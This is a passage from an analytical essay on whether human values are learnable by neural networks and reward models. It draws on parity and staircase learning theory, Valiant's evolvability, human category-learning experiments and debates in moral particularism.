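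The parts of a goal can also correlate only weakly with the whole. If an act is wrong only when ten separate facts all hold, and each holds half the time, then only one act in 1,024 is wrong and each fact's correlation with wrongness is about 0.002. Detecting a correlation that small takes hundreds of thousands of examples, but learning a ten-bit parity is still far harder.

### Harm, consent and competence

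Suppose that an act is wrong if it harms someone, unless that person consented and was competent to consent. Write +1 for yes and −1 for no, and let h, c and m stand for harm, consent and competence. If +1 means that the act is wrong, the rule is

verdict = −¼ + ¾h − ¼(c + m + hc + hm + cm + hcm).

When all eight combinations are equally likely, the number in front of each term is its correlation with the verdict. Harm has the largest, and a learner that looks only at harm gets seven of the eight combinations right. Among harmful acts, those without consent are always wrong and those with consent are wrong half the time, so the learner can then easily notice that consent matters. Among harmful acts with consent, competence determines the verdict, so the learner needs only one new fact at each step.

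This makes the rule a staircase function, in which each complex term extends a simpler term that is also present. Here hcm extends hc, which extends h. The simplest staircase on these facts is h + hc + hcm.

If the verdict is hcm alone, an act is wrong when exactly one of the three facts holds or when all three do. Knowing only one or two of the facts does not help predict the verdict, so the learner has to find all three at once. The rule is also morally absurd. It condemns a harmless act towards a competent adult who did not consent, and it permits harming a confused patient who consented. People do not seem to hold rules like this, which is much of why the optimistic view is intuitively appealing.

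Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared the two kinds of function by training the same five-layer network, with the same settings, separately on a ten-step staircase and on the product of the same ten bits, using 30-bit inputs. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly, learning the terms from shortest to longest and ending with the ten-bit product. It made no progress when that product was the whole target. They also proved that a suitable network can learn any function with the staircase property in polynomial time, as long as the function has a limited number of terms and none is too weak.

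### The cost of a leap

Real goals may have missing steps. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) measures these gaps with a quantity called the leap. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one term of a function introduces, when the terms are listed in the order that makes this number smallest. The staircase has a leap of 1, while the product of harm, consent and competence has a leap of 3.

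They conjecture that learning a function of a few relevant inputs out of d takes roughly d^(L−1) training steps, where L is the leap, or roughly d steps if the leap is 1. Finding the bare product of harm, consent and competence among 100 facts would therefore take on the order of 10,000 steps, slower than the staircase but still practical. The differences matter much more with ten facts. The table applies their formula to 100 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

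| Goal | Leap | Approximate training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Product of ten facts | 10 | 10¹⁸ |
| The same, plus the product of the first five | 5 | 10⁸ |
| Full staircase of ten facts | 1 | 100 |

A single intermediate term thus saves a factor of ten billion. In one experiment, a network with 300 neurons learned a function that depended on 14 of 100 bits and had terms of one, five, nine and 14 bits. It could not feasibly have learned a parity of 14 bits without the smaller terms. The error stayed level for long periods and dropped each time the network learned the next group of bits.

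The general formula is still a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, for two-layer networks under a modified procedure that trains the layers one after the other. The conjecture assumes that the inputs are independent and that the number of relevant inputs stays fixed as the total number grows.

Under these assumptions, a goal is easy if all combinations of facts are equally likely and each relevant fact only ever pushes the verdict in one direction. Every relevant fact then has some correlation with the verdict by itself, so the leap is 1. This holds even for rules with exceptions to exceptions. Suppose a defendant is guilty unless he has an alibi, unless the witness lied, unless the proof of the lie is forged. The answer flips at every stage, much as a parity does, but an alibi always helps the defendant and a lying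 witness always hurts him. A learner can start with the alibi and learn the other facts in order, although each affects fewer cases than the one before.

But leap measures only how hard it is to find the relevant facts, and combining them can still be hard. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a weighted sum of many inputs plus a parity of some of them. The sum reveals every relevant input, so the leap is 1, but the network may still fail to learn the parity. Suppose that 100 considerations each matter a little, and that the goal also depends on the parity of a hidden ten of them. The learner quickly discovers that all 100 are relevant, but it still has the same 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates for the parity as before. A low leap therefore doesn't ensure that a mixed goal like this one can be learned easily. Feldman's result on monotone rules is a similar reason for caution.

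### Algorithms that training can reach in stages

The staircase results are an exact version of a broader argument about what gradient descent can learn. Training changes a network a little at a time, and keeps a change only if it reduces the average error. A network can therefore learn an algorithm only if the algorithm can be built up from simpler ones, through additions that each reduce the error and are small enough to find without extraordinary luck. Parity can't be built up this way, because the parity of only some of the hidden bits predicts the answer no better than a guess. If the argument is right, any complicated goal that a network has learned must have had useful simpler versions.

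The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes a related hypothesis, that deep learning works because it searches for simple algorithms made of reusable parts. By its own description, the essay is a snapshot of unfinished research. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) follow much of the field in assuming, without testing, that natural data have structure at several scales. In a text, for example, the topic and tone stay fixed over long passages while the grammar changes from word to word.

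A path of gradual improvement also has to be steep enough to follow. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* proves this for tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of network in which each node multiplies the signals it receives. From any imperfect state of these networks, there is always a path to lower error along which the error never rises, even when the target is a parity. But for a parity of n bits, there is a state in which the network gives the same answer to every input, and moving a small distance r from that state lowers the error by at most about r^(n/2+1). With 32 bits and a distance of 0.1, that is about 10⁻¹⁷, too small to detect with any practical number of examples.

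It is an open question whether any human reasoning resembles parity, where a half-finished calculation reveals nothing about the answer. Much moral deliberation does not seem to, because a person who stops halfway usually has a fair idea of the verdict. Even if some moral reasoning does, a network might still learn it by first learning useful parts from easier examples, though the resulting method may be clumsier than the best one.

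### Tasks that simple functions do not fit

Neural networks tend to fit their training data with simple functions, a tendency called simplicity bias. This bias helps if most things worth learning are simple, so the success of networks is evidence that they are. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues looked for tasks where the bias hurts. Earlier work had traced it largely to the activation function, the rule that each neuron applies to its total input, so they had an algorithm design a new activation function for each dataset. They then checked whether the resulting networks were more accurate and whether they computed more complex functions.

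On four standard image classification datasets, the new activation functions barely helped. When the search started from the usual activation function, it ended close to an already popular variant. On 16 real tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data with a series of yes-or-no questions. The new functions closed the gap, mostly by letting the networks change their answers more abruptly, but on some of these datasets simple functions worked best.

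The bias also affected which of two cues a network used. Teney and colleagues made training images by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. The ordinary network relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Changing the activation function shifted this reliance to the photograph.

The tasks closest to parity were 22 arithmetic problems, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 27. Parity is the same kind of addition, but with division by 2. One activation function designed for all 22 tasks raised the average score from 19.9% to 61.5%. So one network may learn a task that another can't, but to find that network, a designer or search algorithm must already have solved examples of the task.

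Moral judgments resemble image labels in that similar cases usually get the same verdict. But as in tabular data, a single detail, such as whether a patient signed a form, can reverse the verdict. Teney and colleagues suggest that such abrupt changes are what make tabular data hard for networks, though they tested small networks and no moral data. They also speculate that language models may be more flexible, because a language model's first layer can give each word almost any representation before the simpler processing begins.

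### How far success on other tasks carries over to values

Deep learning's record is biased evidence about whether networks can learn human values, because researchers did not pick the tasks at random. If networks could learn only half the tasks that people care about, and researchers dropped the ones where training failed, the published record would still consist almost entirely of successes. This weakens the common argument that networks can probably learn values because values are natural and networks have learned most of the natural tasks that people have given them.

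Researchers also adjust their networks to fit the tasks. Teney and colleagues conclude that the field arrived at its standard designs by trial and error, largely by trying to improve performance on images. The match between those designs and image classification therefore comes partly from decades of tuning, so it is weaker evidence about natural tasks in general.

This objection weakens the argument but does not defeat it. The successes that Poggio and Fraser list include protein folding, Go, driving and writing near-human text. People wanted machines to do these things long before networks could, so nobody chose them for being easy. They also have little in common, which makes it unlikely that networks happen to suit one narrow kind of problem. It would be surprising if values were so different from all these tasks that simple features predicted nothing about them, and reward models already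 show otherwise.

The record is much less informative about mixed goals. Researchers usually judge success by average accuracy, and few tasks have perfectly clean labels. If a hidden parity decided 5% of the cases in a well-known dataset, researchers would probably attribute the resulting errors to noise or ambiguity. Many natural tasks could therefore contain a small, hard part that no one has noticed. Success on those tasks is good evidence that networks can learn the bulk of human values, but weak evidence about the rest. Stronger evidence would have to come from a process that selected values for being learnable. The obvious candidate is the passing of values from one generation to the next, because children have always had to learn them.

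## The case from how humans came to have their values

Humans probably got their values through natural selection and learning, and neither seems able to find a hidden parity. Natural selection acts on how well organisms do on average, and children pick up much of what they value from a modest number of examples. If human values were like parities, the argument goes, nobody would have them. And if selection and learning produced these values by building on partial successes, gradient descent should be able to find them too.

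The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave the claim about selection a precise form, although he was writing about biology and not about values.

### Evolution as learning from averages

*Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning. An organism faces changing conditions, described by n yes-or-no variables, such as whether each of n proteins is present. The ideal function gives the best response to every combination of these variables. The organism responds by its own rule, gaining a point whenever its response matches the ideal one and losing a point whenever it doesn't. Its fitness is its average score, which equals the correlation between its rule and the ideal function.

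In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants of the current rule, and each variant meets a sample of conditions. A variant is beneficial if its average score beats the current rule's by at least a set tolerance, and neutral if the two scores differ by less than that. A beneficial variant takes over if there is one. Otherwise a neutral one does, which may be the old rule unchanged. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if a single mutation mechanism reliably reaches nearly perfect fitness for every function in the class, from any starting rule. The number of variants, conditions per variant and generations must all stay below a fixed power of n and of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

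Suppose the best response is to make an enzyme exactly when signals 1, 2 and 3 are all on, and all combinations of signals are equally likely. An organism that always makes the enzyme is wrong seven times in eight. A mutant that requires signal 1 is wrong three times in eight, one that requires signals 1 and 2 is wrong one time in eight, and one that requires all three is always right. Requiring an irrelevant signal also helps at first, because the organism then makes less of an enzyme it rarely needs. Once the rule includes all three relevant signals, dropping the irrelevant one helps. Valiant proves that rules of this form are evolvable when all combinations are equally likely, with about n² variants per generation, where n is the number of signals.

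If the best response is a parity of ten signals, no series of small improvements leads to it, because a rule that uses only nine of the ten has a fitness of zero. Valiant's proof covers every possible mutation mechanism, because a learner can imitate any evolutionary process in the model by using statistical queries to estimate the fitness of each variant. Kearns had already shown that no efficient learner can find parities from such queries when all inputs are equally likely, so parities are not evolvable under that distribution. Valiant grants that parities may look biologically unnatural, and replies that his theory predicts this.

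Conversely, some mutation mechanism can evolve anything that a learner can find efficiently from correlational queries, which give the learner only the correlation between the label and some function of the input. Feldman proved this equivalence between evolvability and learning from correlational queries. His later paper *Robustness of Evolvability* shows that several changes to the rules of mutation and selection do not affect which classes are evolvable. Changing the measure of fitness can. If responses can take intermediate values and fitness depends on the squared error, evolution can reach everything that is learnable from statistical queries of any kind, but that still excludes parities. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to ideal functions that slowly change.

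How much this rules out depends on the size of the parity. For ten signals out of 100, the counting bound with a tolerance of 0.01 requires at least about 1.7 × 10⁹ fitness tests. A population of 10,000 in which every individual tried a different variant would need 170,000 generations, or more than four million years at 25 years per generation. Each individual would also have to meet about 10,000 conditions for its average score to be accurate enough. But the same population could try every parity of three signals out of 100 in 17 generations. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that selection gave people a parity of many signals, but it gives little reason to doubt a parity of two or three.

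### Building in stages

Valiant's theorem concerns one stage of evolution with one ideal function. He thinks evolution as a whole consists of many stages, and calls this evolvable target pursuit. The rules that evolve in one stage become inputs to the next, so evolution can build circuits of any complexity as long as each layer is beneficial when it appears. If the environment first rewarded the parity of signals 1 and 2, then the parity of that result and signal 3, and so on, a population could evolve a parity of any length.

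*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reported a similar process in populations of computer programs that copied themselves with occasional errors. Programs earned extra running time by performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest was "equals", which outputs whether two bits are the same and is therefore a two-bit parity. "Equals" evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers rewarded all nine functions, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only "equals", even though the latter populations tried more variants on average. No particular simpler function was essential. In 360 further populations, the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, and 34% still evolved "equals".

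A learner can easily find a two-bit parity from averages by testing every pair of inputs. It was hard for the programs to produce because a working version took a median of 28 instructions, and a half-finished version received no reward. The experiment therefore illustrates the value of intermediate rewards rather than how hard parities are to learn.

For a parity of ten morally relevant facts to evolve this way, ancestral conditions would have had to reward smaller parities one after another, which seems unlikely. More plausibly, earlier stages supplied useful features. If evolution had already produced ways to detect pain, kinship or anger, a value that is simple in terms of those features could still look complicated in terms of an untrained network's raw inputs. So the fact that a value evolved doesn't show that it is easy to learn from a different starting point.

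The distribution of situations matters for the same reason. *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) reviews results for mechanisms that must work under every distribution of conditions. Under that requirement, even rules that check whether all of a set of signals are present are not evolvable, and neither are rules that compare a weighted sum of signals with a threshold. The evolution of a value may therefore have depended on partial credit that ancestral conditions provided and today's training data may not. Ancestral conditions also surely did not follow the uniform distribution in Valiant's theorem, so they may have given partial credit even for some parities.

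### Values that selection did not shape

The theorem applies only to functions that selection favoured. Valiant notes that his definition is meant to describe evolution towards a target under stable conditions, and that biological evolution involves other phenomena. Some human values may be by-products of traits that evolved for other reasons. Others may have spread by chance, particularly in small populations, where luck can outweigh small differences in fitness.

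By-products and chance weaken the argument considerably, because having a complicated rule is much easier than finding a particular one. Someone who buys a combination lock can set it to a random number in seconds, but a thief has to search for that number. A brain could end up with an arbitrary condition on some of its verdicts because of how its parts happened to fit together, without anything having to select that condition from trillions of alternatives. But an AI system that learns from the brain's verdicts would have to search for the condition among those alternatives.

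It is unclear how far this possibility extends. An accident in one person's brain would produce a quirk rather than a human value, so a widespread parity would need a shared cause, such as a gene that everyone carries or a culture that teaches it. Accidents are also not especially likely to produce parities. Most random changes to a rule that combines harm, consent and competence would leave the verdict correlated with at least one of the three.

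People also don't inherit all the values they hold as adults. Genes may give a child hunger, fear and an attachment to its parents, but they don't give it a view on copyright or the rights of future generations. Even if every inherited drive were easy to learn, the values people develop from those drives might not be. The argument therefore also needs evidence on how individuals learn.

### How people learn rules from examples

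In 1961, the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins tested how easily people learn rules about three yes-or-no features. Each rule split the eight possible combinations of features into two categories of four. There are only six such rules if we count rules that differ only by swapping or relabelling features as the same. The original study had six participants, so Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues repeated it with 120 students in *Comparing models of rule-based classification learning* (1994). Each student learned two of the rules.

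The students saw squares or triangles, large or small, with solid or dotted lines inside. They sorted one figure at a time and were told after each answer whether it was correct. A student finished after 32 correct answers in a row, or after 400 trials. The error rates in the table are averages over all 400 trials and assume that students who finished early would have made no more mistakes.

| Rule | Best accuracy from one feature | Average errors | Average trials needed |
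|---|---|---|---|
| One feature decides | 100% | 1.0% | 44 |
| Parity of two features | 50% | 3.2% | 85 |
| One feature with exceptions (three rules) | 75% | 6.1–7.5% | 122–134 |
| Parity of all three features | 50% | 14.3% | more than 190 |

The three-bit parity was clearly the hardest, as the argument from learning would predict. But the two-bit parity was easier than the three rules that a single feature partly predicts. A learner that simply followed each feature's correlation with the answer would make no progress on the two-bit parity, but would quickly reach 75% accuracy on those three rules. Nosofsky and colleagues favour the explanation that people can focus their attention on relevant features. The two-bit parity requires attention to only two features, while those three rules require attention to all three.

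Of the 40 students who attempted the three-bit parity, 36 learned it to criterion within 400 trials. There were only eight figures, so they could have memorised the answers. Memorising is impossible when the answer depends on ten facts out of 100. The experiment shows that people find even a small parity unnatural, but it cannot show that they are unable to learn a large one.

The psychologist Jacob Feldman (not the Feldman of the evolvability proofs) studied a much wider range of such rules in 2000. He found that a rule's difficulty increased with the length of its shortest logical formula, written with "and", "or" and "not". Such a formula mentions features four times for a two-bit parity and ten times for a three-bit parity. With an added operation for "exactly one of the two", the three-bit formula would mention each feature only once. Because difficulty increased with the length of formulas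 that lack this operation, the result suggests that people do not naturally think in parities, which is some evidence that their unstated values do not contain them.

In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 87 people learn to sort eight cartoon bees into good and bad by wing length, body pattern and number of legs. Each person saw every bee 48 times. The researchers also trained small neural networks, with 20 hidden neurons, on the same rules. Both people and networks first mastered the bees that a one-feature rule classified correctly, and only later the exceptions. The researchers then estimated which rule each person was using at each point, and measured how often changing a single feature would reverse the rule's answer. This became more frequent as people learned, as it did in the networks.

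Early rules still influenced people after they had learned better ones. In a final test, the researchers hid one feature of each bee and gave no feedback. Among 20 participants who had gone beyond the simple rule, those who had relied more on a feature during training also relied more on it in the test. If moral learning works the same way, people who know the exceptions may still fall back on a crude rule when they lack information.

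In each of these tasks, though, at least one feature predicted the answer better than chance. The experiment therefore shows that people and networks learn in a similar order when they can start from a predictive feature, as with a staircase function. It does not test what either would do with a full parity.

### Learning by being told

People learn their values from rules stated by parents, teachers and laws, as well as from verdicts on examples. A stated rule can convey a parity that no practical number of verdicts would reveal. For example, a speaker can convey a parity of ten facts by listing them and saying that an act is allowed when an even number of them hold. The listener can apply the rule immediately. Religious and legal codes contain many arbitrary rules that a child would be unlikely to work out by watching others. Whoever first made up such a rule did not have to work it out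 either, because they chose it.

This reply works only for values that someone can put into words. People often make confident moral judgments without being able to state a rule that explains them, and they can't teach a rule they can't state. Children must get this unstated part of human values from inheritance, examples or partial explanations. Philosophers make a related argument that people could not learn moral words if the things those words cover had nothing in common.

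The argument from learning is therefore strongest for the part of human values that nobody can write down, which is also the part that developers most need a reward model to learn from examples. Even there, it is not a proof, because a child can also learn in ways that don't amount to querying an average, such as remembering a single humiliating episode for life or asking why. A child may thus learn things that gradient descent on verdicts would miss.

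### The low-dimensional bottleneck

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that evolution compressed human motivation into a small number of channels so that small genetic changes could adjust behaviour. If so, human values might have only about ten dimensions rather than 1,000 or more, and an AI system would need far fewer examples to learn them. The post also suggests that inconsistency in human values may be a good sign, because one would expect such compression to produce it.

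To estimate the number of examples, the post uses a formula from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They study a learner that watches an expert, such as a skilled driver, and tries to do equally well by the expert's own standards. They assume that those standards are a weighted sum of k features, such as keeping a safe distance and staying in the middle lane. The learner knows the features but not the weights. It records how much of each feature the expert's behaviour produces on average, and then looks for behaviour that produces similar averages. Abbeel and Ng prove that it suffices to watch

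m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. Here ε is the acceptable loss in performance, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and γ is a number below 1 that determines how far ahead the expert looks. The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, which gives the following figures.

| How far ahead the expert looks | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
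| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

From this, the post concludes that complex values could require at least 20 billion demonstrations, and that a bottleneck would reduce the number by a factor of about 200. But Abbeel and Ng prove only that this many demonstrations are enough, so a learner may need fewer. Most of the factor of 200 comes from how their proof adds up errors across features. They assume that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so if every feature average is accurate to within some margin, the total reward is too. The number of examples needed to estimate k averages to a fixed accuracy grows only with the logarithm of k. By this calculation, going from 10 to 1,000 features less than doubles the number of demonstrations.

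The number of reward features is not the statistical query dimension. A weighted sum of 1,000 known features is easy to learn from averages, while a reward with only one feature could be extremely hard to learn if that feature were an unknown parity of ten facts out of 100. A learner could fit this problem into Abbeel and Ng's framework by listing every possible ten-fact parity as a known feature, but k would then be 1.7 × 10¹³, and the formula would require about 10¹⁹ demonstrations even with the shorter look-ahead. The bottleneck therefore makes values easy to learn only if the learner can already compute the features that pass through it.

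Commenters on the post raise a similar objection. One points out that a language model may represent how good something is along a single direction in its internal activity, but that this direction relies on everything the model already knows about goodness. A model may also have a single direction for elephants, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. Another objection in the discussion is that a simple reward system may not lead to simple values. A brain with simple built-in rewards can still learn complicated values, because what it learns also depends on its experiences in a complicated world.

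*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* does offer a test. If values have about ten dimensions, a model's predictions of someone's choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and then level off. But a mixed goal would produce the same pattern, so a researcher would also have to check whether the remaining errors are mostly noise, for example by asking the same people the same questions again. If people answer the difficult questions consistently and the model still can't predict their answers, the model is missing some part of their values.

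### What people can comprehend

A final argument is that human values cannot be more complicated than what humans can comprehend, because a person has to be able to consider two things to prefer one to the other. Comprehending a thing here means knowing how it behaves in ordinary circumstances, so a prehistoric hunter could care about his spear without knowing that it was made of atoms. If whatever limits human comprehension is simple, an AI system might be able to work out roughly where human values lie without learning them in detail.

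Critics reply that people often judge things by means they do not understand. Someone can find a song beautiful without knowing how their brain produces that response. One could count this unconscious processing as part of the ability to comprehend, but then the claim is only that people's values are limited to what their brains can compute, which is true of any values a brain could have, including parity-like ones.

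Another problem with the argument is that a rule can be easy to apply but hard to find. Anyone who can count can understand a parity of ten facts and apply it in under a minute. A stricter version of the argument might appeal to short-term memory, which holds only a few items at a time. If a judgment could combine at most four facts out of 100, there would be about 3.9 million sets of four to consider, which a computer could easily search. But a person who checks the facts one by one only has to remember whether the count of true ones so far is odd or even, which takes one bit of memory however long the list is. Memory limits therefore rule out large parities only for judgments that people make at a glance, not for slow, step-by-step deliberation.

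## The case that moral distinctions follow no simple feature

Moral particularists hold that morality does not consist of principles, and that whether an act is right depends on how its features combine in each case. Their opponents, the generalists, think principles are essential to morality. If the particularists are right, simple features might be poor guides to what people value. But neither side writes about statistical queries, and a moral rule can be as irregular as particularists believe without being hard to learn from averages.

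### Reasons that change direction

The best-known argument for particularism starts from holism about reasons, the view that a consideration that counts for an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. Its leading defender, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, contrasts holism with atomism, the view that a reason always counts the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates holism with a funny remark. Usually, a remark's humour is a reason to make it. If the remark would also be offensive, its humour may be no reason at all, and holists call the offensiveness a defeater. A receptive audience is an enabler, because humour counts only if someone will appreciate it. An overly sombre mood is an intensifier, because it makes humour a stronger reason than usual.

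Holism implies that any consideration could affect the moral verdict differently in another case, but not that this happens often. How well a consideration correlates with the verdict depends on how often it does, so holism alone implies nothing about the correlation. Aristotle, whom particularists often regard as a forerunner, wrote that moral generalizations hold only "for the most part". The features in such generalizations still correlate with the verdict.

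Holism doesn't rule out principles either. On one reading of Kant, a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only when it is consistent with the moral law, so its relevance depends on context, but a principle determines how. A hidden parity is an extreme example. If morality were a parity, holism would be true, because each relevant fact would count for the act in half of all contexts and against it in the other half. Particularism would still be false, because we could state the whole rule in one short sentence without exceptions.

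### How well context can hide a reason

*Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton 2002) presents pleasure as the particularists' leading example. That someone would enjoy an act is normally a reason to do it, but enjoyment of another person's humiliation counts against the act. Let p be +1 if an act gives pleasure and −1 if it does not, and let c be +1 in innocent contexts and −1 in cruel ones. If nothing else matters, the verdict is p × c, where +1 means approval. This formula also gives +1 for cruelty that nobody enjoys, which is absurd, but it lets context hide the effect of pleasure as much as possible.

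The correlation between pleasure and the verdict is the average of p × p × c. Since p × p is always 1, this is the average of c. If half of all contexts are cruel, the correlation is 0, and pleasure alone does not predict the verdict. If 90% are innocent, the correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and a learner that looks only at pleasure is right 90% of the time.

Suppose that ten independent modifiers can each reverse the effect of pleasure, and that each is in its usual state 90% of the time. The correlation is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Predictions based on pleasure alone would be only 55% accurate, but about a thousand examples would be enough to detect the correlation. The table shows how the correlation changes with the number of modifiers and how often each is in its usual state.

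| Modifiers | Usual state 50% of the time | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.125 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0000001 | 0.001 | 0.11 |

Even a correlation of zero is not a serious obstacle if there is only one modifier, because 100 facts form only 4,950 pairs and a learner can test the product of every pair. If ten balanced modifiers are hidden among the other 99 facts, there are about 1.6 × 10¹³ possible sets. A changeable reason is therefore hard to learn only under three conditions, none of which holism implies: many modifiers affect it, the learner doesn't know which facts they are, and each is nearly as likely to be in one state as the other.

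Most of the modifiers that holists describe strengthen a reason (intensifiers) or remove its force (defeaters), rather than reversing it. Suppose half of all acts give pleasure, and a defeater makes pleasure irrelevant to the verdict half the time. The correlation between pleasure and the verdict is then 0.5. A reversal that happened equally often would bring it to 0, because only reversals can cancel what a learner has picked up from other cases.

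Some considerations may also never change direction. Cullity's half of *Particularism and Moral Theory* defends the view that some reasons vary and others do not. Roger Crisp goes further, arguing that the variable reasons depend on more basic ones that stay fixed. On his account, an enjoyable act is sometimes prudent and sometimes cruel, but prudence always counts for an act and cruelty always counts against it. Particularists reply that cruelty can vary too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of a platoon leader who is cruel to his soldiers in training because they are about to go to the battlefield. But cruelty would disappear from the averages only if it counted in an act's favour about as often as against it.

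### Adding and multiplying

Shelly Kagan's 1988 article *The Additive Fallacy* criticises the common practice of testing whether a factor matters morally by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In a famous pair from James Rachels, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Smith seems no worse than Jones, so Rachels concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

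Kagan replies that this assumes each factor adds a fixed amount to the moral status of an act, whatever the other factors are. If killing seems much worse than letting die in another pair of cases, the same reasoning would prove the opposite. He asks why moral factors should combine by addition rather than by multiplication or some other function. A newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites Frances Kamm's Principle of Contextual Interaction, according to which a property can have different effects in different contexts.

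Even if moral factors multiply, they need not form a parity, which is a product of factors that are each +1 or −1. One moral factor can cancel another without reversing it. If self-defence multiplies the wrongness of killing by zero, killing still never counts in an act's favour, so it remains correlated with wrongness.

Averaging across contexts also avoids the mistake that Kagan criticises. If a factor is present half the time regardless of the other facts, its correlation with the verdict is half the average difference it makes across all contexts. Rachels's pair shows the difference in only one context, and it could be zero there even if killing were strongly correlated with wrongness overall. Kagan's objection is a good reason not to generalise from a single pair, but it is no reason to expect the differences to cancel across many pairs.

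Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, shows exactly which verdicts addition cannot produce. He gives each factor a value of +1 or −1 and a weight, and assumes that one ought to act when the weighted sum is high enough. Suppose a bomb that would destroy all life goes off only if two switches are in opposite positions. Both are now up, and two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to flip a different one at midnight. We ought to panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards, so the rule is a parity of two facts. If both get past, the sum is w₁ + w₂, which must be negative. If neither does, the sum is −w₁ − w₂, which must also be negative. Adding these two inequalities gives 0 < 0, which no weights can satisfy.

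But verdicts that addition can't produce may still be easy to learn. Keeling's main objection concerns cases where an act needs two reasons together and cases where either reason is enough. With the threshold fixed at zero, two equal reasons, one for and one against, give a tie. A tie must count as no in the first kind of case and as yes in the second, so one additive model cannot handle both. Yet these are the "and" and "or" rules, which are easy to learn because each reason correlates with the verdict.

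Defenders of addition can reply that the example misidentifies the reasons, because whether to panic depends only on whether the bomb will go off. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues similarly about happiness, which seems good in a virtuous person and less good in a vicious one. He suggests that what matters is whether people get what they deserve, and that we should generally revise our list of values when the items on it don't combine by addition.

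These replies amount to choosing better features, which help a learner only if it can already compute them. In the bomb example, someone still has to work out from the switches whether the bomb will go off. We could make any parity additive in the same way, by treating its result as a single feature, but a learner without that feature would still face the original problem.

### Nothing in common

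The shapelessness thesis goes further than holism. It says that the things falling under a moral term share no pattern that can be stated in non-moral terms. Simon Blackburn named it, but philosophers usually credit the idea to John McDowell. Margaret Little illustrates it with cruelty. Kicking a dog, mocking a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while causing pain with a spinal tap is not. She argues that we can't say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty.

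McDowell accepts that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. Roberts (2011) explains in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that this doesn't require cruel acts to form a group that someone could recognise without the concept of cruelty. If they don't form such a group, an outsider who doesn't share a community's evaluations could never learn to predict which acts its members would call cruel.

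This is the closest the philosophical debate comes to a claim about machine learning. In its strongest form, the claim conflicts with the fact that reward models predict human verdicts on new cases better than chance. But reward models may not be outsiders in the relevant sense, because developers usually build them from models already trained on a great deal of moral writing. Roberts also considers only whether an outsider could match the community's use of a term exactly. She allows that a rough description may be available, such as that tactful acts have something to do with concern for other people's feelings. Such a description is enough for weak learning, so her version of shapelessness could prevent only high accuracy.

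In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. He distinguishes the weak claim that the meaning of "cruel" contains no non-moral pattern from the strong claim that cruel acts have no such pattern at all. A pattern too complicated for anyone to state or think about would still be a pattern, so our failure to find one does not establish the strong claim. By this standard a parity is not shapeless, since all the acts it permits share the property that an even number of certain facts are true of them.

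Väyrynen also argues that the same difficulty arises for non-moral words. "Horse" and "red" are notoriously hard to define in independent terms, and he makes similar points about pain and some concepts in biology. Yet image classifiers recognise horses very well. So although particularists have good evidence that moral concepts are hard to define, this is weak evidence that the concepts are hard to learn.

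### The argument from learnability

The most influential reply to shapelessness is *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith 2000). People encounter a finite number of acts while learning what "right" means, then apply the word to acts they have never seen, so they can't have learned every case separately. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that people must have learned a pattern that right acts share, even if it is very complicated. If such a pattern exists, a principle can connect it to rightness, so particularism is false.

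The pattern may be a list of alternatives, such as having feature A, B or C. Jackson, Pettit and Smith use this idea to answer Wittgenstein, who argued that games share no single feature and only resemble one another in overlapping ways. However, a parity can also be written as a list of alternatives. For ten facts, the list has 512 entries, one for each combination with an even number of true facts. So arguing that such a pattern exists does not show that the statistical query dimension is low.

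The argument's premise is more informative than its conclusion. If people pick up the pattern from a modest number of examples, then human learners can find it, which is a stronger claim than that it exists. This counts against large hidden parities, at least for the part of morality that people learn from examples rather than inherit or hear stated as a rule. But it shows only that the pattern is easy to find for a learner with a child's starting point.

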